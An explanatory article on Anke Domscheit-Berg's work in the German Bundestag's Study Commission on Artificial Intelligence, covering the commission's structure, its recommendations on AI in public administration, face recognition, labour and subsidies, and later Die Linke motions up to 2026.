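# Anke Domscheit-Berg in the Bundestag's Study Commission on Artificial Intelligence, 2018–2020

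## The commission and Domscheit-Berg's place in it

Anke Domscheit-Berg is a German politician and author who sat in the Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament, from October 2017 to March 2025. Her background was in digital policy. After years at the consultancies Accenture and McKinsey, she worked as a lobbyist for Microsoft until 2011. She also co-founded a German open-government network and argued that public authorities should publish their data online in machine-readable form. She had belonged to the Greens and then to the Pirate Party. In 2017 she won a seat on the Brandenburg list of Die Linke, a left-wing party, but she did not join the party until 2021.

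From September 2018 to October 2020, Domscheit-Berg represented Die Linke's parliamentary group (*Fraktion*) on the Bundestag's Study Commission on Artificial Intelligence (*Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz*) and chaired the commission's project group on AI and the state.

A study commission is a group of Bundestag members and outside experts that the Bundestag sets up to examine a broad subject and recommend action. It has no role in lawmaking, and parliament and government are free to ignore its report. In the English summary of its final report, the Bundestag (2020) described this commission's brief as studying AI and its effects on society, the economy and the environment closely, and making recommendations to lawmakers. Several other German bodies were working on AI in the same years, but not for the Bundestag. Constanze Kurz, a computer scientist who had sat on an earlier study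 commission, said that a study commission advises only the Bundestag, whereas the Digital Council and the Data Ethics Commission belonged to the government. She was speaking in a panel discussion in September 2018, printed as FIfF-Kommunikation's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2019).

### The founding motion of June 2018

The governing coalition of the conservative CDU/CSU and the Social Democratic SPD proposed the study commission. In May 2018 the two groups agreed to table a motion for it. The text of their decision, published by the CSU-Landesgruppe (2018), treated AI largely as a matter of competition, in which Germany was to take the lead in innovation. By June the liberal FDP and Die Linke had joined as sponsors, and the commission had a longer title, "Social Responsibility and Economic, Social and Ecological Potential". The Bundestag adopted the motion on 28 June 2018. (The official English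 summary gives 26 June, but the debate and vote were on the 28th.) The SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Künstliche Intelligenz ist was wir daraus machen* (2018), published the same day, presented the motion as a joint decision of the four sponsoring groups.

Domscheit-Berg did not speak in the debate. Two other members, Petra Sitte and Jessica Tatti, spoke for Die Linke, and the Bundestag's *Plenarprotokoll 19/42* (2018) contains both speeches in full. Sitte, who thought "machine learning" the more accurate name for the subject, wanted the commission to address both rules that could not wait and questions well beyond daily politics. Her example of an urgent issue was text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of material, on which machine learning relies and which the EU's planned copyright reform threatened to restrict. The broader questions were how to deal with systems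 whose decisions people can no longer readily follow, or with machines that have traits once thought exclusively human, and ultimately who dominates whom. Sitte also hoped that the commission's findings would not be filed away without influencing political action.

Tatti's speech was more combative and more about economics. She complained about slow broadband, saying there was no point in talking about self-driving cars without fast connections. She also warned that the copyright reform would entrench the largest internet companies, since only they could afford to build upload filters. She asked for a legal framework for transparent AI, so that its development would not be left to firms such as Google, Amazon and Alibaba alone. She also wanted further training for employees, support for small businesses and open-source providers, and a dependable welfare state. Tatti said the commission had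 to question "neoliberal patterns of thought" so that the digital transformation would not serve only large corporations.

Every group except the Greens and the far-right AfD sponsored the motion, though the Greens had helped to shape it. Anna Christmann praised the commission's broad brief, which she credited to good talks between the groups, and Dieter Janecek thanked the coalition for taking up Green ideas. Neither said outright why the Greens had not signed, but Christmann said they had wanted more courage on public participation and that it was wrong to let the commission meet behind closed doors.

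Accounts conflict over whether the AfD was asked to co-sign the proposal. Marc Jongen of the AfD said he regretted that nobody had asked his group, and passed on a rumour that Chancellor Angela Merkel had forbidden it. Tankred Schipanski of the CDU replied that the sponsors had asked every group and that he could not say why the AfD had stayed out. Nothing else in the Bundestag debate settles the matter. All groups, including the AfD, then voted for the commission.

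Some speakers doubted that the commission would achieve much. Martin Hebner of the AfD, who had worked on an AI project at a financial company, asked what a body reporting in 2020 could still decide about a technology that firms were already using. Nadine Schön of the CDU/CSU answered that politicians set the conditions for companies rather than telling them how to run their business. Mario Mieruch, a member without a parliamentary group, raised much the same worry as Sitte. He said experts from the Bundestag's study commission on the internet and digital society, which had ended five years earlier, were still complaining that hardly any of their proposals had led to a political decision.

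### Members, project groups and special votes

The commission first met on 27 September 2018, with the Bundestag's president, Wolfgang Schäuble, present (SPD-Bundestagsfraktion, *Bundestag setzt Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz ein*, 2018). It had 19 members of the Bundestag and 19 expert members (*Sachverständige*). The parliamentary groups nominated the experts, who were formally independent of them. The FDP nominated Aljoscha Burchardt, a computational linguist at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, who belonged to no party and said on the panel with Kurz that he answered only to himself. He also said that a small circle with one representative from each party set the rough direction before the full commission met.

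That autumn the commission had not yet decided how to divide the subject. Burchardt mentioned three options: by ministry, by technology or by area of use. The commission chose an approach close to the last and formed six project groups, each of which drafted the part of the report on its own field. The members then drew on the groups' discussions to write a general report (*Mantelbericht*) on themes common to all fields, such as data, law and ethics. The expert Lothar Schröder, a trade unionist, and the SPD member René Röspel later compiled a reader of extracts from the final report. They count 94 meetings of the commission and its project groups in total (Schröder and Röspel 2020). Because of the pandemic, the commission did most of its work by video conference from spring 2020 and did not make a planned trip to Russia and Finland.

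The Bundestag's membership list of 12 June 2020, *Besetzung der Projektgruppen der Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz*, lists one chair for each of the six parliamentary groups. Die Linke had one full place in every project group and divided the six places among three members of the Bundestag, who each covered two fields.

| Project group | Chair | Die Linke's member | Die Linke's deputy |
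|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI and the economy | Ronja Kemmer (CDU/CSU) | Jessica Tatti | Florian Butollo |
| 2. AI and the state | Anke Domscheit-Berg (Die Linke) | Anke Domscheit-Berg | Katharina Zweig |
| 3. AI and health | Anna Christmann (Greens) | Petra Sitte | Achim Kessler |
| 4. AI and work, education, research | René Röspel (SPD) | Jessica Tatti | Florian Butollo |
| 5. AI and mobility | Daniela Kluckert (FDP) | Anke Domscheit-Berg | Andreas Wagner |
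| 6. AI and media | Joana Cotar (AfD) | Petra Sitte | Katharina Zweig |

Butollo, a sociologist, and Zweig, a computer scientist, were Die Linke's two expert members, while Kessler and Wagner were members of the Bundestag. Domscheit-Berg thus had a computer scientist as her deputy in the group on the state, which covered public administration, security and infrastructure. She already knew Sitte, having worked part-time in her office in the months before the 2017 election.

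Chairing her project group did not give Domscheit-Berg a majority. In the group on the state, CDU/CSU and SPD together filled eight of the thirteen full places, the AfD two, and FDP, Greens and Die Linke one each. The mobility group had the same distribution. Even allowing for the independence of the experts among those eight, she could not have carried a recommendation against the coalition's side, so what her group agreed is poor evidence of what she wanted.

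Members who lost an argument could put their disagreement in writing. A project group's draft went to the full commission for discussion, and the group published a summary of its provisional results, which could already record disagreement. The Bundestag's *Projektgruppe „KI und Wirtschaft“ Zusammenfassung der vorläufigen Ergebnisse* (2019) has a footnote in which a minority of the group on the economy objects to funding AI as such and would fund only AI that promotes the common good. Tatti sat in that group, but the footnote names nobody, so it does not show whether she was in the minority.

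In the final report, members recorded such objections in special votes (*Sondervoten*), dissenting or supplementary statements that they signed by name and the Bundestag printed with the majority's text. Other members could answer with a reply (*Replik*). Each special vote applied to particular chapters, and both large and small groups could file one. Eight CDU/CSU members of the Bundestag and six experts, for instance, signed one against passages on data and law. Members filed 71 special votes, which are the most reliable guide to individual positions because they are signed.

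### The dispute over closed meetings

The Greens' complaint of June 2018 about the commission's closed meetings persisted after the vote. In the debate, Janecek had cited France as the model, where the government had discussed AI at more than 200 local events before settling its strategy. There was also a German precedent, as the earlier commission on the internet had tried to work openly throughout. Members of Die Linke applauded when Christmann criticised the closed meetings. Before the final vote, the Greens proposed an amendment, which the speeches suggest was about public access. It failed despite support from Die Linke, the AfD and one FDP member. The Bundestag recorded the vote by parliamentary group, so the record shows Die Linke's position but not Domscheit-Berg's own, although the demand would have fitted her campaigning for open government.

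Parliamentary television broadcast the commission's public opening session. Burchardt told the panel the next day that little had happened there beyond 38 people introducing themselves. Whether later sessions should be open was still in dispute. The Greens were pressing for every meeting to be public, and other parties were partly divided, though Burchardt believed nobody opposed openness in principle.

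Burchardt said he often agreed with the Greens, but he disagreed here. He argued that politicians sometimes had to be able to show where they stood, and that a scientist had to be able to say something without his boss following it on television. He favoured closed discussions with occasional public sessions, and added that outsiders do not sit in on Coca-Cola's marketing meetings either. Kurz doubted that the Bundestag could be compared with a soft-drinks company. The objection is reasonable, because the public has a claim on its parliament that it does not have on a private firm. But Burchardt's first argument does not depend on the comparison, because members of a commission meant to reach agreement need to be able to change their minds, and that is harder in front of a camera.

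In practice the commission came close to what Burchardt had wanted. The agenda (*Tagesordnung*) for its 14th meeting set aside the first twenty minutes for a public talk by the two heads of the Data Ethics Commission. Questions and discussion followed in private, and the members later turned to a project group's draft report. The next meeting, a retreat on 29 and 30 November 2019, was closed throughout, according to the Bundestag's *Tagesordnung* (2019). The public had access to the experts' presentations, the provisional summaries, an online platform for comments in spring 2020 and a livestream of the results that September. The Bundestag cites these as proof of a cross-party wish to involve citizens, but none of them showed how members bargained over the text. The main evidence today of who argued for what in the closed sessions is the special votes and what members said elsewhere.

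### What the commission meant by AI

The commission deliberately described AI *systems* rather than define artificial intelligence, a term its members found awkward, emotionally charged and likely to raise inflated hopes as well as fears. In the wording that Schröder and Röspel reproduce, AI systems are intelligent systems that humans design and that consist of hardware, software or both. They capture, process and analyse data and produce suitable behaviour to solve complex problems and tasks in interaction with the digital or physical world. The description does not explain "intelligent", the word that most needs explaining, and it would cover a great deal of ordinary software.

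The commission then narrowed its focus to learning systems, which start from a configuration supplied by humans and adjust how they work as they train on data to perform a task. After that, the report uses "AI system" to mean a learning system. This leaves classic expert systems, whose rules people write by hand, largely outside the inquiry, even when an authority uses them to make decisions about citizens. The commission also noted that people often find the behaviour of AI systems hard to follow, and warned against taking words such as "learn" and "judge" to imply human learning or judgement.

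The commission also limited itself to "weak" AI, meaning systems already in use or realistically expected within a few years. It held that no existing system came anywhere near human abilities and that one was very unlikely to do so in the short or medium term. Scientists disagreed about how near one could ever come. AI has advanced quickly since. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), the evaluation organisation METR reported rapid growth in the length of the tasks, mostly in software, that AI models complete about half the time.

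## The project group on AI and the state

Domscheit-Berg's project group divided its subject among three working groups, one on public administration, one on smart cities and open data, and one on internal, external and IT security. According to Kreowski's *Ein kurzer Einblick in die Arbeit der Enquête-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz* (2019), the commission ran its project groups three at a time. The group on the state published a provisional summary on 18 December 2019. Its final text, a compromise among its members, became chapter C.III of the commission's report.

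The chapter starts from the view that the state must take particular care when it uses AI, because it exercises sovereign powers. Someone applying for a residence permit cannot choose a different authority if they distrust its software, whereas a bank customer can switch banks. The group applied this duty above all to systems that affect whether people can take part in society, for example by influencing who receives a benefit.

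### Rules for public administration

The group wanted government offices to use more AI. It recommended that authorities search their procedures systematically for uses, and that federal ministries follow what other authorities and countries were doing. It hoped for free services at any hour in several languages, and for officials to have more time to advise people in person. It also proposed a Social Innovation Fund to pay for applications that serve the common good.

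Most of the safeguards concern procedure. In the passages that Schröder and Röspel reprint, an authority that wants to buy or build a system must define the system's purpose, its quality targets and the measure of fairness it will apply. It must also assess the likely consequences, the legal position and the data. Once the system is running, the authority must keep evaluating it and be ready to redesign it or switch it off.

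Choosing a measure of fairness in advance is difficult because common measures conflict. A benefits office might want its software to approve the same share of applicants in every group, or to make errors at the same rate in every group. If the groups differ in the share of applicants who qualify, software that performs better than chance cannot do both.

The group also wanted a risk classification for every state system built on a statistical model learned from data. The class would determine how transparent and traceable the system had to be. If a wrong result could cause more than trivial harm, the authority would have to be open about the underlying data, the kind and quality of the inputs, and its quality criteria.

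The full commission did not go that far for AI in general. The Data Ethics Commission had recommended sorting AI systems into risk classes in advance, an idea the Bundestag describes as controversial among the study commission's members. The general report warns against blanket suspicion of AI systems and would limit requirements to high-risk applications. That limit also requires some way to identify high-risk applications, so the members probably disagreed less about whether to classify than about setting general classes before anyone knew how a system would be used.

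To address discrimination, the group recommended that authorities regularly check both the system's recommendations and the officials' final decisions where fundamental rights are at stake and equal treatment is especially important, as with access to social benefits. This is sensible, since even-handed recommendations can still lead to unequal treatment if officials follow them for some applicants and override them for others. The group also wanted to train officials in the statistical nature of the results, and to give associations of citizens and disabled people, among others, a say while the authority was still choosing criteria and data.

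### May a learning system decide an application?

German law already allows authorities to issue some decisions entirely by machine. Section 155 of the Fiscal Code sets the limits for taxes, section 31a of Book X of the Social Code for social benefits, and section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act for general administration. According to the commission's general report, what these provisions mean for learning systems depends on how much discretion the law leaves the authority.

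If a statute requires an authority to issue a parking permit to anyone who lives in the district and has paid the fee, the official has no discretion once both conditions are met. German lawyers call this a bound decision (*gebundene Entscheidung*), and statutes usually signal it with words such as "must". A machine may make such a decision alone if legislation expressly allows it. If the authority refuses the permit, a court can check where the applicant lives and whether the fee has arrived without needing to know how the software reached its result.

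If the statute says that the authority *may* waive the fee for people in financial difficulty, the official has discretion (*Ermessen*), a choice between several lawful outcomes. The commission drew the same conclusions for cases with a margin of assessment (*Beurteilungsspielraum*), where the law leaves an evaluation, such as an exam grade, largely to the authority.

The reasons for a decision matter in both kinds of case. Article 19(4) of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, guarantees that people can have a court review what the state does to them. When a court reviews a discretionary decision, it checks whether the authority considered the relevant facts, ignored irrelevant ones and stayed within the law, rather than making the choice again. The court therefore has to know which considerations led to the decision. If the software refused a waiver to a poor applicant because of their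 postcode, the refusal might well be unlawful, but a judge could not discover that reason from the numbers inside a neural network.

The commission found that neural networks and other learning systems did not yet offer insight into their reasoning, whereas classic expert systems, with their handwritten rules, did. It concluded that a system is unsuitable for discretionary decisions as long as outsiders cannot follow its reasoning.

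This argument does not fully explain the current law. Opacity is no reason to exclude an expert system, because its rules can be inspected, yet under section 35a even a fully transparent machine may not decide a discretionary case alone. The prohibition seems to need a further justification, perhaps that a person should consider the individual circumstances.

The commission's test is about the considerations that led to a decision, so software does not pass it merely by writing a plausible justification afterwards. One could object that officials are opaque too, and that the reasons they write down may be rationalisations. This is a fair argument against holding software to a standard that no human meets, but officials can be questioned and held responsible for their decisions.

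A system may well advise an official instead of deciding alone, and no statute covered that case when the commission reported. Its members reasoned from the principle that the state needs a legal basis to impose burdens on people. Officials who often depart from the software's recommendation still decide for themselves, but if they typically follow it, the recommendation itself begins to burden the applicant and the case for a statute becomes stronger.

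Nobody knew how officials responded to AI recommendations, so the project group called for research into the sociological and psychological effects of those recommendations. Officials might agree with a system out of deference or because it was usually right, and a high rate of agreement would not show which. A better test would be to give them some deliberately wrong recommendations and count how many they catch.

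The group's chapter is not consistent on this point. One passage rules out learning systems for the time being wherever a decision has to be explained or involves discretion. Two pages later, the chapter expects AI decisions or recommendations, depending on how much latitude the rules leave, to relieve officials of work. The passages fit together only if the first is about systems that decide alone. Since German authorities normally have to give reasons for written decisions, a stricter reading would keep learning systems out of much of the administration that the group wanted to modernise. (The commission treated employment offices and welfare administration separately, in the project group on work.)

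### Smart cities and IT security

On smart cities, which use networked data to manage things such as traffic and energy, the group focused mainly on the supply of data. It wanted cities to publish anonymised data in machine-readable form, free of licence fees, and the Bundestag to extend the Open Data Act. It also asked whether authorities should supply open-source tools for analysing the data. These proposals are close to what Domscheit-Berg had campaigned for before entering parliament, though that does not show that she put them into the text.

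The group also called for a workable legal framework for AI that supports cities' decisions. It wanted data to be collected and stored continuously, because a system trained on incomplete records will give unreliable results. Qualified people or trust centres would check the data for consistency, integrity and bias. The group also wanted funding for pilot projects that took account of differences between German cities and regions in size, location and economic strength.

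Open data about a city can conflict with privacy. Records of people's movements may not be anonymous even with the names removed, since a few places and times can be enough to single someone out. The general report noted that trying to identify people from anonymised data was not a criminal offence, and recommended only that lawmakers examine whether to punish deliberate attempts.

The group recommended that the state's automated decision systems be technically robust and secure by design, meaning that developers plan for attacks from the beginning. This matters because an attacker who tampers with a benefits office's software may affect every case it handles, not just the one case in an official's file.

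### Face recognition at Südkreuz station

Germany's best-known test of automated biometric recognition, which identifies people from bodily features such as the face, had just ended when the commission started work. From August 2017 to July 2018 the authorities tried the software on camera images at Südkreuz station in Berlin. In *Biometrie und Datenschutz nach der EU-Datenschutzgrundverordnung*, the federal government's answer to questions from Niema Movassat and other members of Die Linke, the questioners describe the trial as a test of face recognition for tracking down wanted people. Die Linke's parliamentary group evaluated the answer and counted about 900 German stations under video surveillance, with more than 6,000 cameras. Südkreuz was the only station with biometric recognition.

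About 300 volunteers supplied photographs, and three competing systems searched for their faces among the people passing the cameras. The volunteers carried transponders that recorded when they were there, so the testers could count the misses. In October 2018 the interior ministry called the trial a success, reporting that the systems had recognised the volunteers in more than 80 per cent of cases and raised false alarms in fewer than 0.1 per cent.

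At those rates, most alarms in everyday use would be false, because almost nobody who walks through a station is wanted. Suppose 100,000 people pass the cameras and ten of them are on a search list. At a hit rate of 80 per cent, the system finds eight of the ten. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, it also flags about 100 people who are not on the list. Only eight of the roughly 108 alarms, about 7 per cent, are correct. That share would rise with a lower false-alarm rate and fall with a shorter search list.

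The Bundestag's *Ergebnisse des Pilotprojekts zur biometrischen Gesichtserkennung am Bahnhof Berlin Südkreuz* contains objections to the second phase of the trial from members who questioned the government about the results. In that phase, the reference pictures came from the station's own cameras, which then had to recognise the same people again. The members thought pictures from other video cameras would have been more informative. They have a point, since the police will often have a picture taken somewhere else, in different light and from a different angle. The members also complained that the official report on the trial hardly discussed the consequences for fundamental rights.

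According to a later summary of the government's answers printed by the Bundestag, no federal statute specifically authorised automated video analysis, but the government considered a general provision of the Federal Police Act sufficient. That is hard to reconcile with the commission's reasoning that an AI recommendation to an official may need its own statute because it burdens an applicant. The case for a statute is stronger when cameras scan the face of everyone who enters a station.

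The government also stated that no federal authority was then using predictive policing, software that forecasts where crimes will happen or who will commit them. For the commission, this was mainly a question about future use or about use by the police forces of the federal states.

The project group gave general guidance on internal security. It wanted lawmakers to weigh the right to security against the restriction of civil and fundamental rights, prevent discrimination and set special requirements for traceability. The Bundestag's English summary adds that an assessment has to consider proportionality, costs and benefits. The summary mentions neither face recognition nor predictive policing.

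In German constitutional law, a measure is proportionate if it serves a legitimate aim, is suitable, is necessary because no milder measure would work as well, and does not impose a burden out of proportion to the benefit. People who agree on this test can still disagree about Südkreuz. Catching dangerous offenders is a legitimate aim, and a system that finds eight of ten is arguably suitable. A supporter could add that officers can check an alarm in a moment. An opponent could answer that the burden falls on all 100,000 passers-by, nearly all of whom have given the police no reason to look at them, and that people may behave differently once they know they can be identified anywhere. The group's wording leaves both conclusions open, which may be why members with opposite views could accept it.

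The demand to avoid discrimination matters more for predictive policing. Software trained on police records learns where officers have found crime before, which depends partly on where they looked. If police use its forecasts to send more patrols to the same districts, they will record more offences there, and the new records will seem to confirm the forecasts.

Members could file special votes against the final report's executive summary as well as its full chapters. The summary lists special votes on its chapters about data, about business and work, and about people and society, but none on the chapter about regulation and government, which contains the passage on public safety. So neither Domscheit-Berg nor Die Linke's other members formally opposed that condensed wording. That doesn't show whether they agreed with the longer text in chapter C.III, and someone who agrees that measures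 should be proportionate could still want to ban face recognition.

### Autonomous weapons

The project group disagreed more openly over lethal autonomous weapon systems, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. All sides wanted the international community to outlaw them (*Ächtung*), but members split over whether international negotiations should aim for a prohibition (*Verbot*).

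*Ächtung* can mean a shared political condemnation, while a prohibition normally requires a treaty that binds its parties. Supporters of a prohibition can argue that a declaration will not stop a state that sees a military advantage in such weapons. Sceptics can reply that the states most likely to build them may abandon talks about a ban, so that the treaty would bind only countries that would never have used them. The final recommendation is closer to the sceptics' position on method, since it calls for the federal government to choose an approach that includes as many states as possible.

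Other accounts of the result omit the split. The Bundestag's English summary refers to a "worldwide ban". Schröder, comparing the commission's report with the demands of the trade union ver.di, marked the demand for a ban on autonomous weapons as fully met. The group's own German text is better evidence, and it shows that the members agreed on condemning the weapons but not on negotiating a prohibition. The lack of an internationally accepted definition also made the subject harder for them to deal with. Without one, it is unclear whether a ban would cover, for example, a ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles.

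### The motions of 2024 and 2026

On face recognition, the project group only asked lawmakers to weigh security against fundamental rights. Domscheit-Berg went further in March 2024, when she put forward a motion to ban it in public places.

Die Linke returned to the subject in March 2026 with a motion by Donata Vogtschmidt and others. According to the Bundestag's *Für öffentliche Räume ohne automatisierte biometrische Erkennungssysteme* (2026), the group argued that the AI Act leaves gaps that conflict with civil liberties and human dignity. By then, biometric recognition had moved beyond trials. The motion describes its regular use around Frankfurt's main station since summer 2025 as the breaching of a dam, and warns that permitting it would end the right to anonymity in public.

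A second motion, Die Linke's *Gesellschaftliche Risiken von KI-Anwendungen ernst nehmen* (2026), by Sonja Lemke and others, dealt with AI in the federal administration. It also addressed the use of untraceable systems in discretionary decisions, the problem the commission had analysed six years earlier. The Bundestag's committee report on the motion, *Gesellschaftliche Risiken von KI-Anwendungen ernst nehmen* (2026), summarises Die Linke's view that AI is no cure-all and carries large risks for society, to which the federal administration must pay particular attention.

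The committee on digital affairs and state modernisation issued its recommendations on both motions on 10 June 2026. Neither motion could pass against CDU/CSU and SPD, which together held a majority. The same majority passed Germany's law implementing the AI Act, which made the Federal Network Agency the central supervisor of AI on the German market. According to the Bundestag, AfD and Greens had voted against the bill in committee and Die Linke had abstained. Opposition politicians and civil society groups complained that the law protected fundamental rights too weakly, according to heise online's *Bundestag passes AI law*.

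The government was meanwhile moving in the opposite direction from the ban Domscheit-Berg had sought. According to a paper printed by the Bundestag, on 29 April 2026 it presented bills to let the police match faces and other biometric data against the internet, analyse data automatically and train AI models on personal data. Die Linke's motion of 7 July, *Nein zu biometrischen Massenerkennungssystemen* (2026), argues that automated face recognition in criminal investigations would allow police and prosecutors to search the entire population biometrically, and that this is unconstitutional.

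## Labour, social policy, the economy and mobility

Jessica Tatti and Florian Butollo handled labour and the economy for Die Linke, while Domscheit-Berg sat in the project group on mobility. The other two groups' recommendations are therefore not evidence of her views on work or social policy. The Bundestag's *Mit Künstlicher Intelligenz jetzt Zukunft gemeinsam gestalten!* (2020), the programme for the public presentation of the results on 28 September, lists Butollo on the panel on the economy and labour.

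All three groups published their summaries on behalf of the majority, so the summaries reflect the commission's compromises better than they reflect what else Die Linke's members wanted.

### Schröder's scorecard

Lothar Schröder compared the final report with 21 demands on AI from ver.di, the service workers' union, in a reader he compiled with Röspel. He marked 15 demands green for agreement, four yellow for partial agreement and two red for no agreement, but gave no reasons. Schröder had helped to write the report and had sat on ver.di's federal executive until September 2019.

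| Demand not fully met | Schröder's mark |
|---|---|
| Fair distribution of work | Partial agreement |
| Stronger social insurance, with contributions from platform operators | Partial agreement |
| A legal right to lifelong further training | Partial agreement |
| A separate data protection act for employees | Partial agreement |
| State-funded part-time training | No agreement |
| Encouragement and protection for whistleblowers | No agreement |

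All of these except the first would need new legislation or public money. Many of the demands he marked green are principles that few members would have opposed, for example that AI should make work easier and better. Some are firmer obligations, such as a binding check for dangers before an employer introduces a system. But 15 out of 21 overstates how much of the union's programme the commission adopted, because a principle counts as much as a legal entitlement.

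### Jobs

In December 2019 the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Der Mehrwert von KI muss sozial sein* cited a federal government estimate that 1.8 million jobs would disappear in the coming years while AI created 2.3 million new ones, a net gain of half a million. That gain is little help to an insurance clerk whose job disappears if the new jobs are for software engineers in another city.

The project group on labour, education and research, which met from October 2019 to June 2020, was more cautious. According to the Bundestag's summary, only 6 per cent of German companies were using AI in 2020 and another 22 per cent were testing it or planning to, so there was not yet much to measure. In earlier waves of automation, new jobs had more than made up for those lost, but the group doubted that this would necessarily happen again. AI might affect cognitive work, which earlier automation largely had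 not. Sudden job losses and a shortage of skilled workers could then occur at the same time.

The group mainly recommended funding programmes to study AI's effects on the labour market, long-term research inside companies, and monitoring of individual industries together with trade associations and unions.

Schröder nevertheless gave a green mark to the demand that AI create more jobs than it destroys. The commission could not guarantee that outcome and did not predict it, so the mark can only mean that its members shared the aim.

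### Co-determination at work

The labour group went furthest on co-determination (*Mitbestimmung*), German employees' legal right to take part in some of their employer's decisions through works councils. It argued that this right has to cover a system's development, use and further development, because learning software changes after it is introduced.

Suppose a warehouse introduces software that assigns orders to its staff, and the works council examines how it operates and agrees to it. A year later, without buying a new system, the company retrains the software on data from its fastest workers, and everyone gets more orders per hour. Under the group's proposals, employee representatives would have helped set the software's goals at the start, and would take part in evaluating it and have influence over the resulting pace and amount of work.

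The group also wanted works councils to have a right of co-determination and initiative on further training, so that they could propose training without waiting for the employer. For technical questions, the councils would have easy access to outside experts paid for by the employer or the public. The group suggested examining whether to expand state-funded technology advice centres.

An employer could object that software changes constantly and that bargaining over every update would make it unusable. The group did not answer this objection directly, but it proposed standards, audits and certificates from neutral third parties, which both sides could rely on. A works council could also agree on limits in advance, such as a maximum pace, and reopen talks only when an update exceeds them.

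Ver.di also demanded that machines never give people orders. Schröder marked this demand green too, although the group accepted that an AI system may initiate actions and coordinate a situation, and so take on "a role as an actor". The group warned that assistance can easily turn into tighter control, more intense work and less value placed on human experience. When a headset directs a warehouse worker to the next shelf, the instruction is hard to distinguish from an order. The group asked how employees could keep a high degree of autonomy, but it did not propose banning such systems.

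On health and safety, it reported the view of one invited expert, Sascha Stowasser of the Institute of Applied Industrial Engineering and Ergonomics. Stowasser considered existing law sufficient for AI and thought only the more detailed technical rules needed updating, for example those for smart glasses and smartwatches.

The union-friendly passages are weak evidence of Die Linke's influence. René Röspel of the SPD chaired the group, and in the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Arbeit mit KI und trotz KI* (2020) he called work his parliamentary group's central theme in the commission. The SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Künstliche Intelligenz ist die nächste Stufe der Digitalisierung* (2020), published when the final report appeared, listed wider co-determination among the recommendations the SPD had secured. Tatti may well have supported that recommendation, but so would several other members.

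### Employee data and hiring

Employers can use AI to sort job applications or assess current employees. The labour group insisted that people continue to make personnel decisions. Employers would have to tell those affected that they were using such a system and explain its purpose, the kinds of data it used and its logic. Providers and users of recruitment software would have to ensure good data and rule out systematic discrimination.

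The group's clearest prohibition covers data that people cannot deliberately control. Applicants choose what to write in a CV, but they have little control over small facial movements or a tremor in the voice. The group's rule would bar companies from feeding such signals into personnel software, even if they predicted performance well, because the rule rests on people's right to decide how they present themselves.

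Otherwise, the group wanted to make existing law more precise. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, including profiling, when they significantly affect a person. The group wanted practical guidance on applying it at work, and standards for anonymising or pseudonymising personal data. It also supported the labour ministry's plan for an index of employee data protection. Ver.di wanted a separate act, which would explain Schröder's yellow mark. The ministry set up an advisory board on the subject in summer 2020. The board presented its recommendations in January 2022, according to a later paper printed by the Bundestag.

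### Employment offices and social insurance

For employment offices and welfare administration, the labour group recommended a framework to help authorities recognise critical applications of AI and examine them appropriately. The offices were to put better service before staff cuts, using any time AI saved to strengthen understaffed departments and to put more effort into advising people and finding them work.

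The advice is sound, but its effect depends on the budget. If software frees up ten posts at an employment office and the finance ministry then cuts them, unemployed people get no more counselling than before. The framework also does not specify which applications are critical. Even a program that suggests vacancies can do harm if it stops suggesting training to people it rates as hard to place. Many decisions of this kind involve discretion, and the law does not let a machine make discretionary decisions alone.

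The group admitted that it had run out of time and had only touched on the future of social insurance. It suggested that another body take up the subject after the commission ended. This was a considerable gap for Die Linke, since Tatti had asked for a dependable welfare state in the founding debate.

A courier who takes deliveries through a platform's app may count as self-employed, and the platform then generally pays no employer's contributions to their pension or health insurance. If more work moves to platforms, the insurance funds lose income and more people reach old age with small pensions. The labour chapter analyses platform work as a structural change, but Schröder found only partial agreement with ver.di's demand that platform operators pay into the social insurance system.

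### Which AI deserves public money

The sharpest recorded disagreement on economic policy concerned subsidies. A minority in the economy group wanted the state to fund only AI that served the common good. The majority wanted the state to spend more and to target start-ups, applied research, the transfer of research to smaller companies, and infrastructure. It expected this to give small and medium-sized firms more freedom to act and encourage them to invest more of their own money.

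The majority based its case partly on international comparisons. In the Bundestag's summary of December 2019, the group noted that the federal government planned to spend 3 billion euros on AI by 2025, more than France or Britain. But in China, the city of Tianjin alone was planning to spend 12.8 billion, and the company Alibaba up to 16 billion. These figures are not really comparable, because a company's investment plans are not a subsidy. The group also conceded that money was only part of the problem. Its chapter cites an economics ministry study in which 5 per cent of companies said they used AI themselves and 75 per cent said it was not relevant to them. A grant alone will not persuade a company that sees no use for AI to adopt it, which is presumably why the group also recommended AI trainers and advice centres.

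The underlying disagreement was about whether AI systems are neutral in value, an "empty shell" as the summary puts it. If they are, the state can fund the technology broadly and regulate harmful uses later. But if developers' choices build values into a system from the beginning, funding is already a decision about what kind of AI will exist. The commission's general report later took the second view, stating in a passage that Schröder and Röspel reprint that technology always has its developers' values written into it.

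Even so, the minority's rule would be hard to apply. Better image recognition can help radiologists find tumours and police recognise faces, and nobody can sort such basic research by its eventual use. Someone would also have to define the common good. A machine-tool maker that uses AI to reduce waste earns more, but it may also save jobs and energy. In the minority's favour, profitable applications can usually attract private investors, so a subsidy may pay a company for something it would have done anyway. Public money makes more difference where an application is useful to society but hard to sell.

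The whole commission accepted this last point. The general report calls for targeted public funding where AI could benefit society but struggles to establish itself on the market. The economy chapter also favours applications that promise social benefit *or* lasting economic value, and mentions limiting new monopolies and pursuing social and ecological goals. The minority won recognition for its priorities, but the "or" still allows the commercial funding it rejected.

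Die Linke is an obvious candidate for the unnamed minority, given Tatti's warnings about large corporations in the founding debate, but Schröder and the Greens' Danyal Bayaz also sat in the group. The day after the date on the summary, the SPD declared that the added value of AI had to be social. That slogan is about who benefits from AI rather than what the state should fund, but it shows that Die Linke was not the only party concerned with the common good.

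Another footnote in the same summary names the SPD and the Greens as rejecting the view that data protection is an obstacle. On funding, however, the summary refers only to "a minority of the project group", which may mean that opinion did not divide neatly by party. It is also unclear who formed the majority.

### Buses, trains and self-driving cars

The mobility group met from October 2019 to July 2020. Its summary, the Bundestag's *Projektgruppe „KI und Mobilität“ Zusammenfassung der vorläufigen Ergebnisse* (2020), attributes no position to Domscheit-Berg.

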